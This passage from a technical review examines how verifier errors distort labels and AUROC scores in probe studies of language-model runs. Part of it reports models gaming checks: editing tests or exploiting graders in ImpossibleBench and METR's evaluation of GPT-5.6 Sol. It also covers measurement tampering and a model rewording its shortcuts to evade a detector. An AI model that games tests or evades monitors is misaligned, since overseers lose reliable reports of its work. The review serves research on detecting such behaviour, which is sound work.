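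For 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, Rajan also found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests. This figure comes from a deliberate search for patches that exploit the tests, so it is not the false-pass rate for a model that is trying to fix the bug. Similarly, the review's figures for the graders of tool-using agents measure how often models exploit a grader, and provide little evidence of how often it misjudges runs in which the model isn't trying to exploit it.

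### Wrong answer keys

An auditor who assumes the answer key is correct can't detect mistakes in it. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each answer matched the reference. If the reference was wrong and the checker rejected a correct answer, the audit counted that as a correct rejection. The measured error rates of answer checkers therefore leave out mistakes in the answer key, which affect the labels just as much.

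Gupta and Joshi report that about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval were wrong, and that 62% of a sample of tasks asking for a database query had annotation errors. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang collected model answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad training labels. They found that 16.4% of these answers were correct and had been marked wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

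By contrast, Mammen and colleagues dropped less than 2% of the database tasks in their probe study because of broken references. The difference from 62% is partly due to the datasets. But their audit was automated, and an automated audit can detect a malformed reference much more easily than a valid query that answers a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. Some errors of that second kind probably remain in their labels.

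### Faults in formal benchmarks

Audits of Lean benchmarks focus on the formal statements because the kernel checks only the proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks and obtained 4,833 findings.

Most of the findings in that number are warnings, and a problem with a warning may not be broken. In Lean, for example, division by zero gives zero instead of an error, so one of the checks flags any division where it can't prove that the divisor is non-zero, even though the statement may be fine. The total also counts some faults more than once, because several of the 13 versions are copies or subsets of one another.

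For 398 findings there was mechanical proof of a serious fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or contradictory assumptions. Half of these (199) come from one mistake in the ProverBench benchmark, whose files used axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model can sometimes "prove" a result by citing one. The other 199 proven faults affect at most 2% of the statements. The true share of faulty statements must be higher, because automatic checks can't detect when a consistent, provable statement differs in meaning from the original problem.

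A faulty statement also doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable statements, corrected them by hand, and gave both versions to two theorem-proving models. Neither model solved any of the originals. After correction, one solved three and the other solved two. The faults had hidden a few successes, but both models failed most of the problems even after correction. The share of defective tasks in a benchmark therefore can't be read as the share of wrong labels.

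Other faults make the problem too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested models on a repaired version of ProofNet, in which people had strengthened formal statements that were weaker than the original problems, and pass rates fell. They also report that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed until then that the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended.

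Faults that wrongly pass runs and faults that wrongly fail them can partly cancel in a benchmark's overall score, but not in a probe study, which uses the label on each run. For example, an impossible statement and a trivial one give two wrong labels, even if the average success rate is right.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could do this kind of auditing. They gave two models 92 problems with known faults or corrections and asked about six types of error in each. One model, GPT-5.2, found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Its reports may be useful for drawing up a list for human reviewers, but an error rate calculated directly from them would be far too high.

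### Model judges lean towards accepting

Gupta and Joshi cite results from Cai and colleagues for a language model used as a verifier on MATH-500. The model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones. It was worse in both directions than a rule checker, which had no false passes. In other studies in their review, judges that scored answers against a list of criteria also passed wrong answers more often than they failed correct ones. A weak judge had a false-pass rate of 19.8% and a false-fail rate of 4.4% on science questions.

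Not every verifier leans this way. One reward model in the review, a model trained to score answers, had a false-pass rate of only 2.0% and a false-fail rate of 39.2%. However, the wrong answers in that test were made by corrupting correct ones, and they may be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes naturally.

A judge's measured performance also depends on which runs it judges. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, as a judge on Skywork-OR1. Its precision was 0.95 on the full set of answers but only 0.57 on those that Math-Verify had not passed, which means that 43% of the answers it accepted from that subset were wrong. The subset contains a much larger share of wrong answers, and its correct answers are hard to recognise. The lower figure is the relevant one when a judge is used to recheck runs that another verifier has rejected.

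### Why more judges add little

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested majority voting among nine judges, all leading models, from seven families and found that their votes were equivalent to about two independent votes.

The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled every item, and Kohli counted their majority choice as correct. For each pair of judges, Kohli measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

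$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average correlation. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

The panel of nine judges got 72.0% of the 1,000 items right, and its best single member got 71.8%. In a simulation with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, the panel reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

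To test whether judges err together because some items are hard for all of them, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and repeated the simulation within each group. Difficulty measured this way explained between 7% and 14% of the gap. More sophisticated voting schemes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct labels.

A more serious doubt is whether this result carries over to verdicts on task success. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and on those an "error" may be a defensible minority reading that the models share. There is less room for interpretation in whether a program works or an answer equals 12. The effective number of votes was also about two on a task that asked which of two responses was better, so the result isn't limited to sentence pairs, but the exact figure of 2.18 may differ for judges of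 mathematics. The safer conclusion is that agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness until someone has measured how often they are wrong together.

Xu and colleagues counted a rejection as wrong only if two models agreed, which protects against errors that only one model makes but not against a misconception that both models share. The result is credible because they also checked 200 cases by hand.

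### Error rates change with the model and the task

An error rate from one audit may not apply to another model. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers had lower recall on answers from stronger reasoning models than on answers from weaker ones. They attribute this to strong models solving harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms that verifiers misjudge more often.

False passes can also become more common. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al., 2026), which studied model judges that had no reference answer. As the model writing the solutions got stronger, the share of wrong solutions that the judge passed rose from 32% to 83%, presumably because a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing. This result doesn't transfer directly to a checker with an answer key, which only compares answers, but it suggests that a judge's good results on an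 older model aren't enough reason to trust it on a newer one.

Zhou and colleagues also found that false fails were concentrated on hard problems. The judge rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. An average false-fail rate would hide this link between difficulty and label errors, which matters for any probe that can detect difficulty.

Errors also cluster within tasks. Gupta and Joshi report a second study by Xin, which examined eight runs of each problem. The intraclass correlation of the checker's failures was 0.53, where 0 means that errors on the same problem are unrelated and 1 means that all runs of a problem have the same outcome. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than the checker. But a checker that can't parse a certain kind of answer will presumably reject it each time the model gives it.

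Repeated runs therefore don't average such errors away. Xu and colleagues saw this effect when they trained models on 5,000 difficult problems with eight runs each. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked all eight runs as failures on 50% of the problems. When language models re-judged the same runs, they did so on only 35%. On roughly one problem in seven, the model had succeeded at least once and Prime Verifier had missed every success.

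### What repairs have achieved

These errors don't make verifier labels unusable. In mathematics, a hybrid checker removes most of the known errors with fairly little extra compute. It applies the rules first and sends only the rejected answers to a model judge. This keeps the rules' high precision on the answers they accept, and the judge can accept correct answers that the rules rejected for unusual notation.

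Huang and colleagues used general-verifier, a small model trained to compare answers, as a second step after Math-Verify. On MATH, adding this step cut the share of correct answers marked wrong from 4.9% to 0.4%, while the share of passes that were wrong rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. On the harder Skywork-OR1 dataset, the first rate fell from 12.3% to 2.4% and the second rose from 1.2% to 2.0%. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did worse as the second step on Skywork-OR1, where 8.0% of correct answers were marked wrong and 5% of passes were wrong.

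Developers have another reason to be wary of model judges, because a model trained against a judge can learn to write outputs that fool it. This is less of a concern for a researcher labeling a fixed set of runs from a model that never trained against the judge. For that researcher, the hybrid's remaining weakness is its reference answers, which both of its parts rely on. Gupta and Joshi found that the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers was rechecking them.

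Test suites are harder to fix, as Rajan's defective repairs show, but the worst faults may be in a few tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that an audit of 16 programs per task predicted where the MBPP tests would accept wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false passes.

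## Runs that pass without doing the task

Most of the errors counted so far are accidental, such as when a program passes because the test suite omits the one case it gets wrong. A model can also pass by exploiting the check, for example by editing a test instead of fixing the program, and an audit counts both kinds of error as false passes.

An accidental pass comes from a gap in the verifier, and the model's hidden states may contain no information about it. In an exploit, the model's own behaviour produces the pass, so its hidden states probably do contain such information. A probe trained on the verifier's verdicts can then learn to treat that information as a sign of success.

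Gupta and Joshi make a related distinction between random verifier errors, which don't depend on what the response contains, and systematic ones, which do. They call a systematic false pass exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. The definition doesn't depend on what the model intends.

### How often models exploit the check

The rate of exploited passes is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because they look the same in the log as honest ones. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest passes impossible. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. One version makes a single expected value wrong, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so no honest program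 can satisfy both tests. They instructed the model to stop and report flawed tests, so a pass counts as cheating.

GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the 103 LiveCodeBench problems whose tests had one wrong value. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

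Cheating rates also depend heavily on the model's prompt and permissions. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with the strictest one. On the SWE-bench version, giving the model a way to abandon the task and call for a human cut its rate from 54% to 9%.

The design is clean but not perfect. A language model wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded those that the original fix or an empty patch still passed, but they couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions. When they hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from solutions general enough to satisfy an unexpected test rather than from cheating. The cheating rates also can't be applied to ordinary benchmarks, where the model can pass by solving the task.

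Gupta and Joshi report exploit rates from less artificial settings. Across 13 frontier models, rates against scripts that grade tool-using agents ranged from 0% to 22.3%. On a benchmark of logic puzzles, one model trained on verdicts gamed the checker on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Because the rates vary so widely, researchers can't rely on a published figure and have to look for exploits in their own data.

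Cheating runs are also hard to find. When Zhong and colleagues had two language models read their transcripts, the models detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, where some runs included a plausible excuse for matching the faulty test.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, exploitation made a prominent capability measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, was measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

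METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same agent software, though it published no figure for the rate. The estimate depended on how METR labelled those runs:

| Cheating runs count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
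|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The same runs give three estimates, the highest more than 20 times the lowest. The lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer points out, while the highest would put it far ahead. METR considers none of them robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

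Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the check passes.

Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. That is why the upper limit of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

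A researcher training a probe has the same three options. If the probe is meant to predict whether the run did the task, an exploited pass counts as a fail. Dropping such runs gives cleaner labels, but the probe's score then doesn't show how it handles exploits, where a warning would be most useful. Both approaches also depend on detecting the exploits, because an undetected one stays in the data as a success.

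### "The check will pass" and "the task was done"

Suppose a dataset has 450 real successes, 50 runs that passed by exploiting the check, and 500 fails. One probe predicts whether the check will pass, so it gives all 500 passes the same high score and all the fails the same low one. Another predicts whether the task was done, so it gives the high score only to the 450 real successes.

The first probe has an AUROC of 1 against the verdicts, and the second has only 0.95 because it gives exploited passes the same score as fails. A researcher who trusts the verdicts would choose the first probe. But the first probe has an AUROC of 0.5 when separating real successes from exploited passes, while the second has an AUROC of 1. Labelling more runs with the same verifier would not correct the choice.

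*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general form of this problem. Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks good whatever happens. The model may still represent the tampering internally, because this helps it predict the footage, but a person watching the footage would not know about it.

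One remedy is to train something to read that knowledge out of the model. If the training labels come from people who watched the footage, it could learn to report either what happened or what a viewer would conclude. These are the same whenever the cameras work properly, but when someone has tampered with the cameras, the labels match what a viewer would conclude.

A probe trained on verdicts is in the same position, with the verifier in place of the cameras. A good score on verdicts is therefore no evidence that the probe learned the right rule. It won't necessarily learn the wrong one, since that also depends on which rule is easier to read from the hidden states.

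### A benchmark for measurement tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned this argument into an experiment with four text datasets. One consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements then check for the diamond, for example by testing whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". Some programs remove the diamond but leave all three measurements positive.

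The 5,000 programs in the trusted set involve no tampering, so the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set has 20,000 programs. In 40% of them, the diamond is there and all the measurements are positive. In another 10%, all the measurements are positive but the diamond is gone, so one in five apparent successes is false.

The researchers tried to turn a language model that could predict the measurements into a classifier for the diamond itself, without using the true labels. They scored it only on pairs of one real and one false success. A classifier that had only learned to predict the measurements would score about 0.5.

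Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach the maximum performance. Training on the true labels instead made the diamond easy to detect, so the obstacle on the diamond dataset was the labels rather than the model's ability to represent the answer.

Roger and colleagues built the tampering by hand, and the model only read the programs, so their experiment tests the labelling problem but not models that themselves exploit checks. The method also needs a trusted set, which in a probe study could be tasks where the model can't access the tests and a thorough audit has found no false passes.

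### When verdicts are not enough

The trusted set adds knowledge of where the measurements are right, which verdicts don't provide. Moya and colleagues prove that training on verdicts needs some addition of this kind. They consider a monitor that can use the complete training record, including the prompts, responses, verdicts and model parameters, and anything computed from these.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, every response that passes the verifier is correct, and in the second, some are wrong. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, and training depends only on the verdicts, so both worlds produce the same record. A monitor that uses only the record must give the same answer in both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the wrong responses in the second.

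Even if we know that some passing responses are wrong, we can't tell from the verdicts alone which ones they are. For any monitor and any passing response, we can assign correctness in a way that fits all the verdicts but under which the monitor mislabels that response with probability at least one half.

Hidden states can be computed from the parameters and the text, so they add no information to this record. A probe trained only on verdicts therefore can't be guaranteed to identify false passes. But this rules out only a guarantee that holds for every assignment of correctness consistent with the verdicts, and knowledge of the task excludes many of these assignments. For example, if the task is to sort an input list, a program that ignores its input can't be correct.

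Audits supply this kind of knowledge directly, since each one reveals whether a particular pass is correct. Moya and colleagues' theorem describes how developers could use audits to correct training as it proceeds. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the model produces a false pass, and let $g_R$ be the direction in which training on verdicts moves the parameters $\theta$. The corrected training follows

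$$\dot{\theta} = g_R - \lambda P_\perp \nabla p_H$$

Here $\nabla p_H$ is the direction in which false passes increase fastest, $P_\perp$ removes the part of it that lies along $g_R$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because of $P_\perp$, the correction doesn't change how fast the overall pass rate is rising at that moment, so any reduction in false passes is matched by a gain in correct ones. False passes become rarer, and correct responses more common, whenever

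$$\lambda \lVert P_\perp \nabla p_H \rVert^2 > \nabla p_H^\top g_R$$

which means that the correction outweighs the push from the verdicts towards false passes.

The conditions are demanding. The audits must cover every false pass that the model could produce during the period. The verifier must stay fixed and never reject a correct response, although answer checkers reject roughly one correct maths answer in ten. The probabilities of correct and false passes must change smoothly and stay above zero, and training must follow the exact gradient rather than the noisy steps used in practice. A further bound, on the share of false passes over time, also requires the correction to stay strong enough throughout. Partial audits can still work if they push the model in roughly the right direction.

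In an experiment with sampled gradients and ordinary training steps, a small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a misleading hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about earlier ones. After ordinary training, the model passed 99.4% of the time on new prompts but was correct only 2.2% of the time. With the correction, it was correct 97.2% of the time when the researchers audited every pass and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

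Those audits were free of errors and the verifier's flaw was simple, but the experiment shows that a random sample of audits can be enough. Moya and colleagues add that the estimate is unbiased only if each pass has a known, non-zero chance of being selected. This also applies to probe studies, so auditing only the suspicious-looking passes would not give the false-pass rate.

### Probes that look for the exploit

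Some researchers train probes to detect exploitation itself, usually called reward hacking. How useful these probes are depends on where the label "hack" comes from.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They converted both copies' hidden states into sparse features (lists of numbers that are mostly zero) and trained linear classifiers to tell the copies apart. They labeled every token from the first copy as a hack, regardless of the text, so the classifiers could learn any difference between the copies, including style or subject matter.

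They then tested the classifier on copies trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data and compared its predictions with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. Across three model families, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.76 and 0.95 on these mixtures. This comparison is better evidence than the training labels because it concerns individual answers. But how good an F1 score is depends on how many answers GPT-4o classified as hacks. If it had classified 80% of them as hacks, a classifier that always predicted "hack" would score 0.89. GPT-4o's judgements may also contain the usual errors of model judges.

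*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead labels individual runs, using 173,561 runs on programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For most runs, GPT-5.4 judged from the final files and test results whether the model had attempted a shortcut. Most runs that failed the tests without changing them were labelled by rule as having no shortcut attempt. A human reviewer, with help from a language model, agreed with the labels on 97.0% of 305 runs.

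Jiang and colleagues compared probes trained to detect any attempted shortcut with probes trained to detect only shortcuts that worked, meaning that the run passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones. When the model could edit the tests, probes trained on attempts detected attempts with a within-task AUROC of 0.96 to 0.998. For probes trained on successful shortcuts, the AUROC for detecting attempts was 0.13 to 0.65, and most of these probes ranked attempts below honest runs. This is probably because only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in that part of the training data had worked, so almost all attempts were labeled negative. When the model could not edit the tests, most attempts worked, and the gap between the two kinds of probe was much smaller.

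These scores probably overstate the probes' ability, because the prompts told the model to get a pass "by any means necessary" and it did little to hide how it did so. A classifier using only simple features of the final files reached 0.985, while the best probe using only hidden states from the run reached 0.987. For finished runs, the hidden states therefore added little to what was visible in the code. Their clearer advantage is that they are available before the run ends.

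Training a model against a detector can also make the detector unreliable. When Jiang and colleagues penalised runs that a word-based classifier flagged, the classifier's AUROC on the model's passing runs fell from 0.96 to 0.14, because the model changed the wording of its shortcuts. A probe on hidden states stayed accurate under similar training, but the longest of these experiments lasted only 360 steps.

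### When the probe and the verifier disagree

Suppose a run passes but a probe gives it a low chance of success. Whether the low score is evidence against the verifier's verdict depends mostly on how the researcher trained the probe.

A probe's low score on a passing run is weak evidence of a false pass if the probe was trained on the same verifier's verdicts. The probe may mainly track difficulty, in which case it will also give low scores when the model solves hard problems. A low score can sometimes reveal an accidental false pass, because the probe fits the majority of its labels and such a run looks more like the failures. But if passes obtained by exploiting the verifier are common and resemble each other, the probe will have learned to score them as successes, and will miss the errors the researcher most needs to find.

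A probe trained on audited runs or a trusted set can provide real evidence. Suppose 2% of passes are false, and the probe flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the correct ones. A flagged pass is then false with probability

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27$$

The flag raises the probability that the pass is false from 2% to 27%, which justifies rechecking the run but not overturning the verdict. The 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate must be measured on audited passes like the ones in question, because ordinary fails may be much easier to recognise than false passes.

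The recheck should include a random sample of passes that the probe did not flag, so that reviewers can find false passes that both the probe and the verifier missed. The reviewers should not see the probe's scores, because the scores may influence their judgement.

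## Theory: what wrong labels do to a probe's score

Unless someone audits every run, some wrong labels stay in the data. Their effect on a probe's measured AUROC depends on how many there are and whether they are related to the probe's scores. Unrelated errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5, by an amount that can be calculated with a short formula. Related errors can raise it, so that a probe scores well even if it has no information about true success.

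### When errors are unrelated to the score

The simple case assumes that truly successful runs have the same distribution of probe scores whether the verifier passes them or wrongly fails them, and that the same holds for unsuccessful runs, whether the verifier fails them or wrongly passes them.

Let *A* be the true AUROC, *a* the wrong-pass share (the share of passes that are unsuccessful) and *b* the wrong-fail share (the share of fails that are successful). The measured AUROC compares passes with fails, which gives four kinds of pair:

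| The pass is truly | The fail is truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the pass scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| successful | unsuccessful | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| unsuccessful | successful | *ab* | 1 − *A* |
| successful | successful | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5 |
| unsuccessful | unsuccessful | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5 |

In the last two rows both runs come from the same group, so neither is more likely to score higher. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

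$$A_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1-a-b)\,(A-0.5)$$

The formula comes from *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015), which derives it differently, through the average of a classifier's two error rates. The factor is 1 when no labels are wrong. When *a* + *b* = 1, the passes and the fails contain the same mix of successful and unsuccessful runs, so the verdicts carry no information.

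### The same verifier on easier and harder tasks

Audits often report false-pass and false-fail rates, which have to be converted into shares. If π is the true success rate, *P* the share of runs that pass, and *f*₊ and *f*₋ the false-pass and false-fail rates, then

$$a=\frac{f_+(1-\pi)}{P},\qquad b=\frac{f_-\,\pi}{1-P}$$

Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 and a verifier has both error rates at 10%. In the first case, the model truly succeeds on 500 of 1,000 tasks. The verifier passes 450 successful runs and 50 unsuccessful ones, so 10% of the passes are wrong, as are 10% of the fails. The factor is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.74.

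Now suppose the tasks are harder and the model succeeds on only 100 of them. The verifier passes 90 of the successful runs and 90 of the 900 unsuccessful ones, so half of all passes are wrong, while only 10 of the 820 fails are wrong. The factor drops to about 0.49 and the measured AUROC to about 0.65. A researcher comparing the two studies might conclude that the model's hidden states predict success less well on hard tasks, although neither the probe's quality nor the verifier has changed.

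Very easy tasks cause the same damage if the verifier errs in both directions. Many verifiers err mostly in one, and then the direction determines which studies suffer. For the same probe, the measured AUROC would be:

| True success rate | Both error rates 10% | Only false passes, 10% | Only false fails, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

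Label errors distort a probe's score most when they affect the model's more common outcome. This happens when a thin test suite passes wrong solutions to tasks the model usually fails, or when a strict answer checker rejects correct answers to tasks it usually solves.

Some published versions of the formula leave out this dependence on the success rate. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives a version for equal numbers of right and wrong answers, in which every label flips with the same probability *p* and the factor is 1 − 2*p*. At 10% true success, this version would predict 0.74 instead of 0.65.

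Terminology can cause the same mistake. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula from the four kinds of pair, as above, but uses "false-positive rate" to mean the share of passes that are wrong. Putting an ordinary false-positive rate into its equation would give the wrong result.

### What survives, and the ceiling

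The factor 1 − *a* − *b* depends only on the labels. If two probes both satisfy the assumption, the better one therefore still scores higher on average, but by a smaller margin. Santilli and colleagues describe the measured AUROC in this case as noisy but unbiased, although their own derivation shows that wrong labels pull it towards 0.5. The ranking of methods therefore stays correct, but the AUROC values do not.

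Wrong labels also put a ceiling on the measured AUROC. A perfect probe has *A* = 1, so its measured AUROC is 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, which is about 0.74 in the hard-task example. A probe with a measured AUROC of 0.72 on those tasks would look mediocre, but its true AUROC would be about 0.95. A measured value well above the ceiling would mean that the estimates of *a* and *b* are wrong or that the label errors are related to the probe's scores.

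Menon and colleagues prove that when errors depend only on the true label, the ranking that is best for the corrupted labels is also best for the clean ones. A researcher can then train a probe on the verdicts as they are, without knowing the error rates. This requires more data, because the guarantee weakens in proportion to 1/(1 − *a* − *b*).

But this result requires the verifier's errors to be unrelated to everything in the hidden state, whereas the AUROC formula only requires them to be unrelated to the probe's final score. If the hidden state reveals what triggers the errors, such as an upcoming decimal, a probe trained on the verdicts will tend to use that trigger in its score. The formula's assumption is therefore least plausible when the same verifier is used to train and test the probe.

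### When errors depend on the run

Suppose that every run would reach the right answer 80% of the time if it had enough room, whatever its length. Half of the runs are long, the output limit cuts all of those off, and the verifier fails them. (This counts as an error only if the researcher means "would solve the task" and not "solves it within the limit".)

Out of 100 runs, 40 pass, all of them short. Of the 60 that fail, 50 are long and 10 are short. A predictor that uses only length and scores short runs higher ranks the pass above the fail in 50 of every 60 pass-fail pairs and ties in the other 10. Its AUROC on the verdicts is (50 + 5)/60, or about 0.92. Its AUROC on true success is 0.50, because length is unrelated to whether a run would succeed.

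A predictor that perfectly identified which runs would succeed, but used no information about length, would score lower on the same verdicts. Of the 60 runs marked as fails, 40 would have succeeded, so the predictor ties when it compares a pass with one of those and ranks the pass higher only against the other 20. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (0.5 × 40 + 20)/60, or 0.67. Selecting the predictor with the higher measured AUROC would therefore mean selecting the useless one.

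Errors tied to difficulty, like those of the model judge whose false fails were concentrated on hard problems, produce a less extreme version of this effect. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and succeeds on 90 and 50. The verifier makes no mistakes on the easy tasks but wrongly fails 25 of the 50 successes on the hard ones. A probe that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones has a true AUROC of 0.74. Measured against the verdicts, its AUROC rises to 0.83, because the false fails all fall on hard tasks, which the probe already scores low. The same number of false fails, spread at random over the successes, would have lowered it to 0.67.

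The general rule follows from the same four kinds of pair. False fails among low-scoring runs and false passes among high-scoring ones raise the measured AUROC, and errors in the opposite places lower it. Santilli and colleagues conclude that the first pattern of errors makes the measured AUROC exceed the true one, but their inequality shows only that it exceeds the value independent errors would have given. For any useful probe, that value is below the true AUROC. A slight dependence between label errors and probe scores may therefore offset only part of the drop, while a strong one, as in both examples, raises the measured AUROC above the true one.

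Any such dependence must come from something in the prompt or output that both causes verifier errors and affects the predictor. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as one possibility, since these may raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap between a right answer and the reference. Researchers have studied length more than any other factor.

### Evidence from uncertainty research

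Studies of uncertainty in language models use nearly the same design as probe studies. They give each answer an uncertainty score, label the answer with a correctness measure, and use AUROC to measure how well the score predicts the label. Many of them use ROUGE-L as the correctness measure. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. The usual variant, F1, combines the share of the answer's words that are in this sequence with the share of the reference's words that are in it.

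Scoring by word overlap penalises long answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of its six words matches, so the F1 score is about 0.29, below a common pass threshold of 0.3. Many uncertainty scores also depend on length. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, each below 1, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. A wordy correct answer then looks uncertain and is also wrongly marked as a failure, so the method gets credit for predicting an error that the model did not make.

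Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods, including logistic-regression probes on hidden states, under seven correctness measures, using four models and four question-answering datasets. The ranking of the methods changed with the measure, and the probes' position shifted a great deal. Answer length, used alone as an uncertainty score, was competitive when the measure relied on word overlap or on similarity between text embeddings, but came last when the measure was a judge model. Four people labelled each of 450 answers, and the judge models agreed with them better than the other measures did.

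*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures the effect. Its main example is perplexity, an uncertainty score based on the average token probability, for Mistral-7B's answers to real search queries. The AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini, a drop of 31% from the original score. The abstract gives the drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score.

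The paper also repeated sentences within the model's answers. AUROC measured with ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Because repetition adds length but no information, this is the clearest evidence that length itself caused much of the apparent success.

The size of the distortion varied, though. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity scored about the same under both measures on the search queries and better with the judge on trivia questions (0.789 against 0.733). Length also carried some real information about correctness. With the judge's labels, the length of a single answer still reached an average AUROC of 0.67 for one model and 0.69 for the other, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Removing everything related to length from a predictor would therefore discard some real information, although part of the signal that remains under the judge's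 labels could be a length bias in the judge.

ROUGE-L is much cruder than a maths parser or a test suite, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to those verifiers. The mechanism can still operate wherever a verifier's errors correlate with something that hidden states encode, such as an approaching output limit, an unusual notation or a difficult problem. A trained probe is more vulnerable to it than a fixed formula like perplexity, because training fits the probe to whatever in the hidden state predicts the labels.

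Researchers can also make a method look better through their choice of correctness measure, even unintentionally. When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over several judges, the lowest token probability in an answer was among the three best uncertainty methods in 12.5% of cases. When they instead picked the most favourable correctness measure for each method, that share rose to 50%. The share for answer length rose from 31% to 56%.

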